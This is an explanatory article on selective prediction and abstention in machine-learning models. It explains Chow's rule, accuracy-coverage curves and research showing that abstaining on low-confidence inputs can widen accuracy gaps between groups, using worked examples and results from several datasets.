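# When abstaining or deleting outputs makes a model less fair rather than safer

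## What does it mean for a model to abstain, and how is it measured?

Most machine-learning models give an output for every input. A spam filter sorts every email, and a program that reads chest x-rays reports disease or no disease for every scan, including the blurred ones. Developers can instead make the system withhold some outputs. Any measure that does this is a suppression, and there are three common kinds.

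A model abstains when it gives no prediction for an input. For example, the x-ray program might pass a blurred scan to a radiologist. Models tend to be wrong more often when their confidence is low, so withholding low-confidence predictions should leave a more accurate set.

Output-class removal deletes a label from the set a model can output, for every input. Google Photos did this after it had tagged people with an offensive label, so the app could not repeat that insult.

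Refusal is a language model's reply that declines a request instead of answering it. A chatbot may decline to say which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, and a reply with no recipe in it cannot help a poisoner. (It also cannot help someone who is about to clean a bathroom.)

All of these measures discard useful outputs along with harmful ones, and the loss may be uneven. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. The theory of abstention, which is much older than chatbots or photo apps, explains how this is possible.

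### Chow's rule

The theory of abstention began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated smudged and badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. His method assigns a loss to each possible consequence and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. One possible action is to reject the character, which is why older papers call abstention a "reject option". Later authors often write this option as an extra output alongside the ordinary labels.

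Chow's rule takes only a few lines to derive. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard penalties of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount *c* for an abstention. For a given input, let *p* be the probability of its most likely label.

- If the model predicts that label, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of predicting is 1 − *p*.
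- If the model abstains, the cost is *c*, whatever the true label turns out to be.

Predicting has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. Suppose abstaining has a loss of 0.2. The model should then predict when its top probability is above 0.8 and abstain when it is below 0.8. At exactly 0.8 the expected losses are equal, so it can do either. Predicting has an expected loss of 0.1 at a top probability of 0.9 and 0.3 at 0.7, so the model should predict in the first case and abstain in the second. With two labels, this means predicting "disease" when the probability of disease is above 0.8, predicting "no disease" when it is below 0.2, and abstaining in between.

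The threshold depends only on the ratio of the abstention penalty to the error penalty. If the error penalty is 10 and the abstention penalty stays at 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.98. In a two-label problem, the top probability never falls below 0.5, so abstaining is useful only if its penalty is less than half the penalty for an error.

Chow's rule is optimal under assumptions that often fail. It needs the true probabilities, but a real model has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. Someone must also specify the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that it would be hard to quantify the cost of a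 self-driving system handing control back to the driver. A single *c* also assigns every abstention the same cost, which is doubtful if one patient's unread scan reaches a specialist the same afternoon and another's joins a six-month queue.

### Selective prediction

One way around the pricing problem is to ask how much accuracy a model gains for each case it gives up. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, built the framework that most later work uses. Their selective classifier is a pair of functions. The first, *f*, is an ordinary classifier. The second, *g*, is a selection function, which in the usual case equals 1 when the model gives its prediction and 0 when it abstains. Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

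- Coverage is the average value of *g*, which is the share of inputs on which the model predicts. The abstention rate is one minus coverage.
- Selective risk is the average loss over the accepted inputs only: E[loss × *g*] divided by coverage. If the loss simply counts errors, one minus the selective risk is the selective accuracy.

In practice, *g* usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. The most common score for neural networks is the softmax response. The last layer of a typical classifier, the softmax, turns the network's raw scores into a positive number for each label, and these numbers sum to one. The softmax response is the largest of them. The model predicts if the softmax response reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise.

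A developer can set the threshold by fixing a target error rate and maximising coverage, or by fixing a target coverage and minimising error. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to meet a coverage target, which is to run the model on data held back from training, sort the confidence scores, and set the threshold at the percentile that gives the target coverage. For 80% coverage, a fifth of the held-out cases score below the threshold.

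Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate, then measured how many images a network could still classify. With no abstentions, their network had a 6.5% error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories. For a target error of 5%, it classified 96% of the test images and abstained on the rest. For a target of 1%, it classified 79%, with a measured error of 0.92% on those images. Their method chose the thresholds for abstaining so that the true error would stay within the computed bound with 99.9% probability.

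The accuracy-coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage for every possible threshold (many papers plot error instead and call it the risk-coverage curve). Its right-hand end, where the model must predict on every input, is the full-coverage accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with an ideal one, in which the model abstains on all the inputs it would get wrong before any it would get right. On the ideal curve, a model with 80% full-coverage accuracy would reach 89% at 90% coverage (0.8 divided by 0.9) and 100% at 80% coverage.

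Real models fall short of this, partly because some inputs are ambiguous and partly because the confidence score ranks some wrong answers above right ones. Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibrating the scores, a popular remedy, does little to help if it only rescales them. The cases stay in the same order, so the model abstains on the same ones at a given coverage.

The curve depends on the model's confidence and on whether each prediction is right. Jones and colleagues combine the two in a single number, the margin, which is the confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. They rescale confidence so that it is zero when a two-label classifier gives each label a probability of one half. The model abstains when the margin is within a chosen threshold of zero, and selective accuracy is the share of the remaining cases with a positive margin. Abstaining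 raises selective accuracy if the error rate is higher among the cases removed than among those that remain.

### The same measures within a group

Each of these measures can also be computed for a single group of people. Jones and colleagues define group coverage as the share of a group's members on whom the model predicts, and group selective accuracy as the accuracy among those members. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. In the setting they study, the evaluator knows each person's group, but the classifier doesn't receive it as an input when it makes predictions, and the same threshold applies to everyone.

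An invented example shows how much the overall figures can differ from the group figures. Suppose a model reads scans from 1,000 patients in two groups, first with no abstentions and then abstaining whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct at full coverage | 720 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 860 (86%) |
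| Answered with the threshold | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 800 (80%) |
| Correct among those answered | 684 (95%) | 60 (75%) | 744 (93%) |

Selective accuracy has risen by five percentage points in each group and by seven overall, but the number of group B patients who received a correct reading has dropped from 140 to 60. The overall figure also gives group B less weight than before, because the group makes up a fifth of all patients but only a tenth of those who received an answer.

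Group figures rest on few cases. Group B's 75% comes from 80 patients, so given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 65% to 85%. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that audits comparing such single numbers with a fixed cut-off raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones, and recommends statistical tests instead. Abstention makes group figures even less certain because every withheld prediction shrinks the sample.

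### Fairness and harm

Whether a gap between groups is unfair depends on what one thinks should be equal. Three definitions matter for the literature on abstention.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group, so a bank would approve an equal share of applicants from each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to it. First, a bank could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor.

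Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people whose true outcomes are the same. The approval rate must be equal across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default, so a perfect predictor always meets the requirement.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define calibration within groups as a match between each score and the share of positive cases among the people in each group who receive it. For example, about 80% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.8 should turn out to be positive cases. They prove that a score can combine this property with equal average scores across groups for people with the same true outcome (a close relative of equalized odds) only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of positive cases. Calibration matters for Chow's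 rule because if a stated confidence of 0.8 means 80% correct in one group and 65% in another, a single threshold of 0.8 lets through predictions in the second group that the model should withhold under the stated costs.

These definitions assume that everyone gets a decision. Once a model can abstain, an evaluator has to choose whether to count the people who got no decision. Imagine 100 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. The model decides on 90 in the first group and approves 81, and it decides on 30 in the second and approves 27. Among those who got a decision, the approval rate is 90% in both groups, which satisfies the equalized odds requirement that creditworthy applicants be approved at equal rates. Among all creditworthy applicants, the approval rate is 81% in the first group and 27% in the second.

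How much such a gap matters depends on the harm it does. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source model-assessment toolkit Fairlearn, distinguishes allocation harms from quality-of-service harms. Allocation harms occur when a system extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some people, even if it withholds nothing from them, as with a face-recognition system whose accuracy is uneven. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides allocation harms into lost opportunities and economic losses.

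Representational harms concern how a system portrays people. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines them by their effect, which is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, and lists stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as the behaviours that produce it. Erasure means failing to recognise that a group exists or that it differs from others in ways that matter. Image taggers are an obvious place to look for these harms. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) notes that computer vision systems seldom decide who gets a job or loan, but their outputs can shape what people believe about a social group.

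Suppressing an output can replace one harm with another. Deleting a demeaning label removes that harm but may cause erasure if the label was also the only accurate name for something. An abstention is a lapse in service if a human steps in quickly, but it is closer to an allocation harm if a loan applicant waits months for a decision. A refusal withholds information, so it may also be an allocation harm under Fairlearn's definition.

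### The people missing from the score

El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input. The formula then divides zero by zero, so researchers must choose a value by convention. *CHASE* (2026), on selective prediction for ambiguous sequences, sets the risk of an empty set of predictions to 0, the best possible score. Rabanser and Papernot set its accuracy to 0, the worst possible score. The definition of selective accuracy doesn't determine which convention is right, because it leaves out the cases without an answer.

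The same gap matters well before coverage reaches zero. In the example of the 1,000 patients, selective accuracy with the threshold was 93%. If the model stopped answering for group B altogether, selective accuracy would rise to 95%, because the calculation would no longer include the patients the model served worst.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that selective risk ignores rejected cases. They propose a "generalized risk" that divides the undetected errors by all cases, answered or not, and average it over all thresholds so that a method cannot score well merely because of where its threshold is set. Across 13 confidence scores and six datasets, the new measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five datasets. Generalized risk still counts only errors. In the example, dropping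 group B would cut it from 5.6% to 3.6%, even though the share of all patients with a correct reading would fall from 74% to 68%.

Another common safeguard is to compare models at a fixed coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention in scientific reasoning, reports error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. In the patient example, requiring 80% coverage would remove the reward for dropping group B, because a model that did so would have to answer for all 800 patients in group A and would score only 90%. But the rule doesn't limit how the 200 unanswered cases are split between the groups, and in the table 120 of them come from group B, which has only 200 members. An evaluator can detect this only by computing coverage for each group, which requires recording the group of every unanswered patient.

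## Why can abstention lower accuracy for the group already served worst?

Average accuracy usually rises when a model withholds its least confident predictions. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets and found that the group with the lowest accuracy generally gained less than the others. On one dataset, that group lost accuracy as the model abstained more. There is some reason to expect the worst group to gain the most. As a Stanford AI Lab blog post explains, wrong answers come disproportionately from that group, so withholding mostly wrong answers should raise its accuracy fastest.

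### Five datasets with a misleading cue

Each dataset contains a spurious correlation, a cue that usually goes with one label without determining it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and blond hair is much more common among the women. A model can therefore score well by relying partly on gender, but it will then do badly on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

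Jones and colleagues formed one group for each combination of label and cue, which gives four groups in most of the datasets and six in MultiNLI, which has three labels.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Group that tends to do worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person's hair blond? | Gender | Blond men |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land |
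| CheXpert-device | Does the x-ray show fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest drain | Patients with fluid but no device |
| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention Christianity |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words such as "never" | "Neither" pairs with a negation word |

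In the first four datasets, the worst group makes up 0.9% to 4.9% of the training data. The researchers trained standard neural networks to do well on average, without giving them group labels. They then raised the confidence threshold and measured selective accuracy for each group.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the worst group followed three different patterns:

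- On CelebA, its accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about a photograph from this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, its accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The Stanford AI Lab post puts the gains at no more than ten points, except at coverage so low that the estimates are unreliable.
- On MultiNLI, its accuracy rose slowly. When average coverage had dropped to 50%, the worst group had gone from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group had gone from 77% to 95%.

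These results used the softmax response as the confidence score. The team repeated the tests with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and treats variation in the output as a sign of uncertainty. The patterns were similar, and the worst group's drop on Waterbirds was more pronounced.

### Confident errors

The chest x-ray dataset shows how this can happen. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) with a chest drain, which is visible on the scan. A model trained on such scans can learn to rely on the drain. It will then be right about most treated patients and most healthy patients, who have no drain, but will tend to be wrong about patients who have fluid and no drain. Jones and colleagues consider this group the most clinically relevant because it includes undiagnosed, untreated patients.

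A model that relies on drains gives a scan without one a high probability of "no effusion". The error therefore comes with high confidence, and a threshold lets it through. Abstention removes only errors that come with low confidence. (The researchers had selected the training scans so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them, so the effect may be weaker in an ordinary hospital's data.)

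*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines ways to reduce discrimination from AI, instead attributes the drop in accuracy to uncertainty concentrated in under-represented groups. This can explain why a group receives fewer answers, but not why the remaining answers would be less accurate. If the model's uncertainty were a good guide to its errors, withholding the uncertain cases would raise the share of correct answers among those that remain, so explaining the drop requires errors that the model makes confidently.

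Direct evidence also shows that a misleading cue can change a model's confidence. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) pasted photographs of birds onto different backgrounds and tested three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. They measured how much the gap between the "waterbird" and "landbird" scores changed. When the prompts named individual bird species, switching between land and water backgrounds changed the gap 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching between two backgrounds of the same type. The bird, its size and its position stayed the same, so the difference probably comes from the type of background, although artefacts from the pasting could also contribute.

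### The 50% line

Jones and colleagues turned this explanation into a theory by studying how margins are distributed within a group. For a two-label task, they define confidence as ½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the predicted label. The margin equals the confidence if the prediction is right and its negative if the prediction is wrong. For example, a probability of about 88% gives a confidence of 1, so the margin is either 1 or −1.

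Let *F*(*x*) be the share of a group with a margin of *x* or less. At a threshold τ, the remaining wrong answers have margins of −τ or below, and the remaining right answers have margins of τ or above. The group's selective accuracy is therefore:

*A*(τ) = (1 − *F*(τ)) / (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ))

A slightly higher threshold removes some right answers and some wrong ones. Accuracy rises if it removes a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the right ones. This condition is *f*(−τ) / *F*(−τ) ≥ *f*(τ) / (1 − *F*(τ)), where *f* is the density of the margins.

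Proposition 1 in the paper identifies a large family of distributions for which this condition either always holds or always fails. The distributions must be symmetric and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of *F* is concave everywhere below the mean, so the ratio *f* / *F* never gets smaller further into the left tail. The normal and uniform distributions have this property, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread.

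Under these assumptions, selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and never rises if it is below 50%. The paper also proves a converse for symmetric distributions, which must be left-log-concave for selective accuracy to keep rising whenever their centre is positive.

The proof compares how quickly the two tails shrink as the threshold τ rises. The tail further from the centre of the distribution shrinks by a larger proportion. When full-coverage accuracy is above 50%, the centre is above zero, so the wrong answers at −τ are further from it than the right answers at τ and disappear faster. Below 50%, the centre is below zero, so the right answers disappear faster and accuracy falls. At exactly 50%, the two tails match and the threshold doesn't affect accuracy. This fits CelebA, where the worst group's full-coverage accuracy was below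 50% and the average was well above it.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose group A makes up 90% of a population and group B makes up the other 10%. Both groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 1.5 for group A and −0.25 for group B. The model abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
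| Full-coverage accuracy | 93.3% | 40.1% | 88.0% |
| Coverage with the threshold | 70% | 33% | 66% |
| Selective accuracy | 99.1% | 31.8% | 95.7% |

Abstention raises average accuracy by almost eight points but lowers group B's by more than eight, so an evaluator who saw only the last column would think it had worked well. The threshold withholds 91% of the wrong answers and 26% of the right ones in group A, compared with 62% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones in group B.

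Group B's low accuracy also means that the model's probabilities are badly calibrated for that group. If they were well calibrated, a model choosing between two labels would be right about group B at least half the time, and the group's selective accuracy would not fall as the threshold rose.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

Real margins are often lopsided, and Jones and colleagues extend their result to some of these cases. If accuracy rises for a symmetric distribution, it also rises when that distribution is skewed to the right, towards confident correct answers. Likewise, a fall in accuracy remains a fall after a skew to the left.

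The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device have accuracy above 50% and a skew to the left, a case the extension doesn't cover. Their accuracy first rose and then fell as coverage dropped. The researchers leave such curves as an open question. Full-coverage accuracy above 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that abstention will help a group.

The theory also applies if the margin scale can be stretched equally on both sides of zero to make the distribution symmetric and left-log-concave. Such stretching keeps the confidence scores in the same order, so the accuracy-coverage curve doesn't change.

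A more practical limit is that the theory takes the margin distribution as given, and nobody yet knows how to predict it from the data and the training method. Measuring it requires labelled examples from the group, and an evaluator who has those can plot the group's accuracy-coverage curve directly.

### Two references for comparison

A group can gain accuracy from abstention and still gain less than it would under an even-handed method. To measure this, Jones and colleagues built two references for each model. At every threshold, both references make as many right and wrong predictions as the real model, so they have the same average accuracy and coverage. The only difference is how those predictions are distributed among groups.

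The group-agnostic reference chooses at random which answers to keep. If the real model keeps 70% of all its right answers and 20% of all its wrong ones, the reference keeps the same shares in every group. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, with "predict or abstain" as the decision. If a group has accuracy *a* at full coverage, and the model keeps a share *r* of all right answers and a share *w* of all wrong ones, the group's accuracy under the reference is *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

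The Robin Hood reference favours the groups with the lowest accuracy. For each wrong answer the real model withholds, the reference removes a wrong answer from the group that currently has the lowest accuracy. For each right answer withheld, it removes a right answer from the group with the highest accuracy.

Neither reference can be used in practice, because both require knowing the true labels and everyone's group. The researchers regard the group-agnostic reference as the least one might hope for and the Robin Hood reference as an optimistic scenario. In their experiments, the real models did much worse for the worst group than even the group-agnostic reference.

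In a milder version of the invented example, group A stays the same and group B's mean margin is 0.4, so group B's full-coverage accuracy is 65.5%. With a threshold of 1, its accuracy rises to 77.3%, as Proposition 1 predicts, but it would have risen to 90.4% under the group-agnostic reference. The model keeps only 42% of group B's right answers and 23% of its wrong ones, whereas the reference keeps 72% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones in each group.

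Jones and colleagues prove that the worst group can never beat the reference in a case like this. Their Proposition 4 applies when the two groups' margins have the same log-concave distribution, except that the worst group's is shifted to the left. (Log-concavity is a stricter condition than left-log-concavity, but normal distributions satisfy it too.) As the threshold rises, two things happen:

- Group B's right answers disappear faster than group A's, because they lie further out in their tail. In the example, group B's share of all remaining right answers falls from 7.2% to 4.2%.
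- Group A's wrong answers disappear faster than group B's, for the same reason. Group B's share of all remaining wrong answers rises from 36% to 59%.

The group-agnostic reference keeps each group's share of the right answers and share of the wrong answers fixed. Group B ends up with fewer of the right answers and more of the wrong ones than under the reference, so its accuracy is lower. In the chest x-ray dataset, the worst group's margin distribution was roughly a shifted copy of the average one, and the group's accuracy was below the reference at every threshold.

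The worst group can beat the reference with other distributions, but it is difficult. When all the groups start above 50% accuracy, this can happen only if the first small increase in the threshold removes at least as large a share of the worst group's errors as of everyone else's. The milder example fails this test because a threshold of 0.1 withholds about 18% of group A's errors and 10% of group B's. If the distributions are log-concave and differ only in position and spread, the worst group needs the narrower spread. In simulations of many pairs of normal distributions, the worst group fell short of the reference for most pairs.

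### Does the disparity grow or shrink?

In the milder example, abstention narrows the accuracy gap between the groups from about 28 percentage points to about 22, but it increases the ratio between their error rates. Group A's error rate drops from 6.7% to 0.9%, while group B's drops from 34.5% to 22.7%. Before abstention, an answer for someone in group B was about 5 times as likely to be wrong as an answer for someone in group A. Afterwards, it is about 26 times as likely.

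Both figures are correct. The gap in points gives the number of extra errors per hundred answers, which matters when adding up harm. The ratio matters when people use one group's results to decide how far to trust the system. For example, a doctor who sees mostly group A patients would find fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred, and might trust the system just as much for a patient in group B. But ratios can mislead, because they become very large whenever the better-served group's error rate approaches zero, even if the other group has benefited a lot.

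"Magnified disparity" therefore needs a stated measure. On MultiNLI, the gap between the two lowest groups grew from 12 to 20 points. The comparison with the group-agnostic reference is a separate test, which a group can fail while the gap in points shrinks, as group B does here.

### Training for the worst group

Large gaps at full coverage make it harder for the worst group to benefit from abstention, so one possible remedy is to close those gaps before allowing the model to abstain. Jones and colleagues tried this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest, instead of the average loss over all examples as in ordinary training. Group DRO requires each example's group label during training, but not when the model makes predictions.

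Models trained with group DRO had much smaller accuracy gaps between groups at full coverage. Abstention consistently improved the worst group's accuracy at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO also made the groups' margin distributions more alike, which it doesn't directly aim to do. This probably matters more than equal accuracy at full coverage, because the margin distributions determine each group's accuracy at every abstention threshold.

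The exceptions included two groups in MultiNLI, where accuracy dropped when the model answered for less than 1% of their members. The researchers read the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset, so the model may well have been right about many of them.

A later experiment had a worse outcome, in which a model's overall error rate rose as it abstained more. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, used group DRO to train DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. This method made the model's confidence a less reliable indicator of whether it was correct. The average gap between its stated probabilities and actual outcomes was 0.134, compared with 0.013 after ordinary training.

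Surana's group DRO model hadn't equalised accuracy across groups, so this doesn't refute the idea of equalising accuracy first. The model's error rate was 20.5 points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity group, compared with a gap of 19.9 points after ordinary training. But the result does show that group DRO doesn't guarantee equal accuracy or useful confidence scores, so developers would need to check both before adding a threshold.

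The need for group labels is a bigger obstacle. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods, including group DRO, for correcting models that rely on misleading cues. They note that group labels are rarely available and that labelling by hand is often infeasible. They also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering images according to which parts had influenced the model's prediction. This worked poorly when the cues were complex or the smallest groups were very small. Even with labels, the validation data contained so few examples from the smallest groups that choosing between models was unreliable.

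### Evidence from newer models

The networks in the original experiments are small and old by current standards. In the most direct follow-up, Sahoo and colleagues tested Google's SigLIP and two versions of CLIP, one from OpenAI and one trained on the public LAION dataset. They did not train the models further on the bird photographs.

One version of the text descriptions used only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", and the other named 200 bird species. The table gives the highest error rate in any group when the threshold was set to target 90% or 70% coverage.

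| Model | Short descriptions, 90% | Short descriptions, 70% | Species names, 90% | Species names, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 57.2% | 60.8% | 30.6% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | 73.0% | 78.6% | 30.0% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | 51.2% | 52.7% | 6.7% | 3.5% |

With the short descriptions, the worst error rate was above 50% for every model and rose as the model abstained more. With species names, it was below 50% and fell with more abstention. These results fit the 50% line, and they mean that a change of wording can determine whether abstention helps or hurts the worst group.

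At a target of 80% coverage, the worst group's error rate was clearly higher than under the group-agnostic reference in five of the six combinations of model and wording. But Sahoo and colleagues found no clear shortfall on NICO++, which has 60 object categories photographed in six kinds of setting.

The usual confidence score is the gap between the top two labels' scores. Replacing it with the top label's score alone removed the clear shortfall on the bird photographs but raised the overall error rate. On NICO++, the replacement raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, so changing the score isn't a general remedy.

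Results for online comments are also mixed. After ordinary training, the error rate of Surana's model fell from 5.35% at full coverage to 0.75% at 70% coverage. At 80% coverage, the extra error on comments that mention Muslims had fallen from 9.3 points to 0.8, and the gaps for comments that mention women or men had nearly closed. For comments that mention white people, the gap fell from 19.9 points at full coverage to 11.4 at 70% coverage, but it grew from roughly four times the error rate on other comments to well over ten times that rate. The test set had only 276 of these comments, so the exact figures are uncertain. Surana attributes the remaining gap to confident errors that pass the threshold.

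Confident errors are still common in some recent medical models. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested vision-language models on brain scans and found that 33% to 46% of all answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8. A model that abstained only when its confidence was below 0.8 would still give all of these wrong answers. The most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong, averaging 0.968. The figures combine all the answers, so they don't show whether some patients get more of these errors than others.

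The strongest counter-evidence comes from a test across languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted, and the researchers accepted an answer only if its probability was at least 0.9.

When it answered every input, Microsoft's model was 88% accurate in English and 58% accurate in its worst language, where its error rate was therefore 3.5 times as high. With the threshold, its error rate was 3.6% in English and at most 7.0% in any other language, so the disparity in accuracy shrank both in points and as a ratio. The other two models also had error rates below 9% in every language.

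One likely reason is that the requests were the same in every language, so language was not a misleading clue to the right answer. Full-coverage accuracy was also above 50% in every language. The result may not carry over to harder tasks. In Yao and colleagues' smaller test on XNLI, a multilingual dataset with the same kind of task as MultiNLI, the error rate among accepted answers reached 29% in Urdu. On the voice-assistant requests, the main inequality was in coverage, because far fewer requests passed the threshold in some languages than in English.

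## Which groups are abstained on more often, and why?

A gap in coverage, like the one between languages in the voice-assistant test, can come from the inputs, from what the model hasn't learned, or from the confidence score. Identifying the cause matters because a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Three causes, one threshold

Some cases are hard for any predictor. If two patients have identical scans and only one of them is ill, no model can tell from the scans which one it is. Even the best possible model will abstain more often on a group with many such cases. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make the more general point that the best possible predictor usually performs better for some groups than for others if their data differ.

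A second cause is too little data from a group, which may keep the model from learning distinctions that better training would have taught it. The third is miscalibration within a group, which can make the model overconfident or underconfident about its members.

An invented example shows how these causes affect abstention. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about five groups of 1,000 people and abstains when its confidence is below 0.8. In group A, it has a confidence of 0.9 for 800 people and 0.7 for the other 200, and both figures match its accuracy. It therefore abstains on 20% of the group. The other groups differ from group A in one respect each:

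- Group B has more ambiguous cases. The model's confidence is 0.9 for 600 people and 0.7 for 400. Both figures are accurate, and no predictor could do better with the same information.
- Group C has the same mix of cases as group A but little training data. For 200 of its people, a well-trained model would be 90% sure of "yes" in 150 cases and 90% sure of "no" in 50. This model can't tell the two kinds apart, so it leans towards "yes" for all 200. That would be right for 140 of them, and its confidence is 0.7.
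- Group D has the same mix as group A, but the model is underconfident about 200 people. Its predictions for them are 90% accurate, but its confidence is only 0.78.
- Group E also has the same mix, but the model is overconfident about the 200 hard cases. Its predictions for them are 70% accurate, but its confidence is 0.85.

| Group | Cause | Abstention rate | What would bring the rate to 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
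| A | (For comparison) | 20% | |
| B | Hard for any predictor | 40% | Better information about each person |
| C | Too little data | 40% | More training data from the group |
| D | Confidence too low | 40% | Recalibration within the group |
| E | Confidence too high | 0% | Recalibration within the group |

The abstention rate alone can't distinguish groups B, C and D. An evaluator with labelled test cases can learn more by checking the model's withheld predictions. In group D, 80% of them are right, although the model's average confidence in them was 74%. In groups B and C, accuracy and confidence are both 70%, so recalibration would change nothing. A developer could distinguish B from C by retraining the model with more examples from each group and seeing whether the abstention rate falls. Group E has the lowest abstention rate, but the model gives 60 wrong answers there that it would have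 withheld in group A.

In real cases, the causes overlap. For instance, more data doesn't always fix miscalibration. Pfohl and colleagues consider populations in which the same recorded facts predict different outcomes in different groups. A model without group membership as an input will then be miscalibrated within groups, however much data it has. To fix this, the model would need that input or a measurement of whatever makes the groups differ.

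Too little data can also lead to confident errors instead of abstentions. *Utterance-level neural confidence measure for end-to-end children speech recognition* (2021) tested a speech recogniser trained on adults. On children's conversations, its error rate spiked at high confidence. The paper suggests that the confidence measure may have transferred poorly to a recogniser it wasn't designed for. A system like this could rarely abstain on children's speech and still transcribe it badly.

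### Pupils' answers

Teaching software often predicts whether a pupil will get the next question right. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, let three such models pass uncertain predictions to a teacher. They tested the models on data from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, using 100 answers from each of 1,493 pupils who were not in the training data. They ran each prediction 100 times with Monte Carlo dropout and abstained on the 20% that varied most between runs. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, from about 72%.

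The abstention rate varied much more by school year than by gender. It was 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 (roughly ages 9 to 13) and 22–29% in Years 9 to 11 (roughly ages 13 to 16). Across girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, it ranged from 19% to 22%.

Mitton and colleagues don't regard the age gap as unfair. They think older pupils probably face harder mathematics, which the models are less certain about, so no group loses more predictions than the difficulty of its questions would explain.

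Their own results give this explanation little support. Question difficulty accounted for only 0.4% to 1.5% of the variation in a closely related measure of the models' uncertainty. By a rough calculation, age group would account for a little over 2% of the variation if the uncertainty scores were normally distributed and the typical rates were 16.5% for younger pupils and 25.5% for older ones. Difficulty could then explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

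If harder questions had any effect, they should have reduced abstention for older pupils rather than increased it. The models' predictions had lower average entropy, another measure of uncertainty, on harder questions (a correlation of −0.62), because the models could confidently predict that pupils would get them wrong. The variation between runs was also slightly lower when pupils answered incorrectly.

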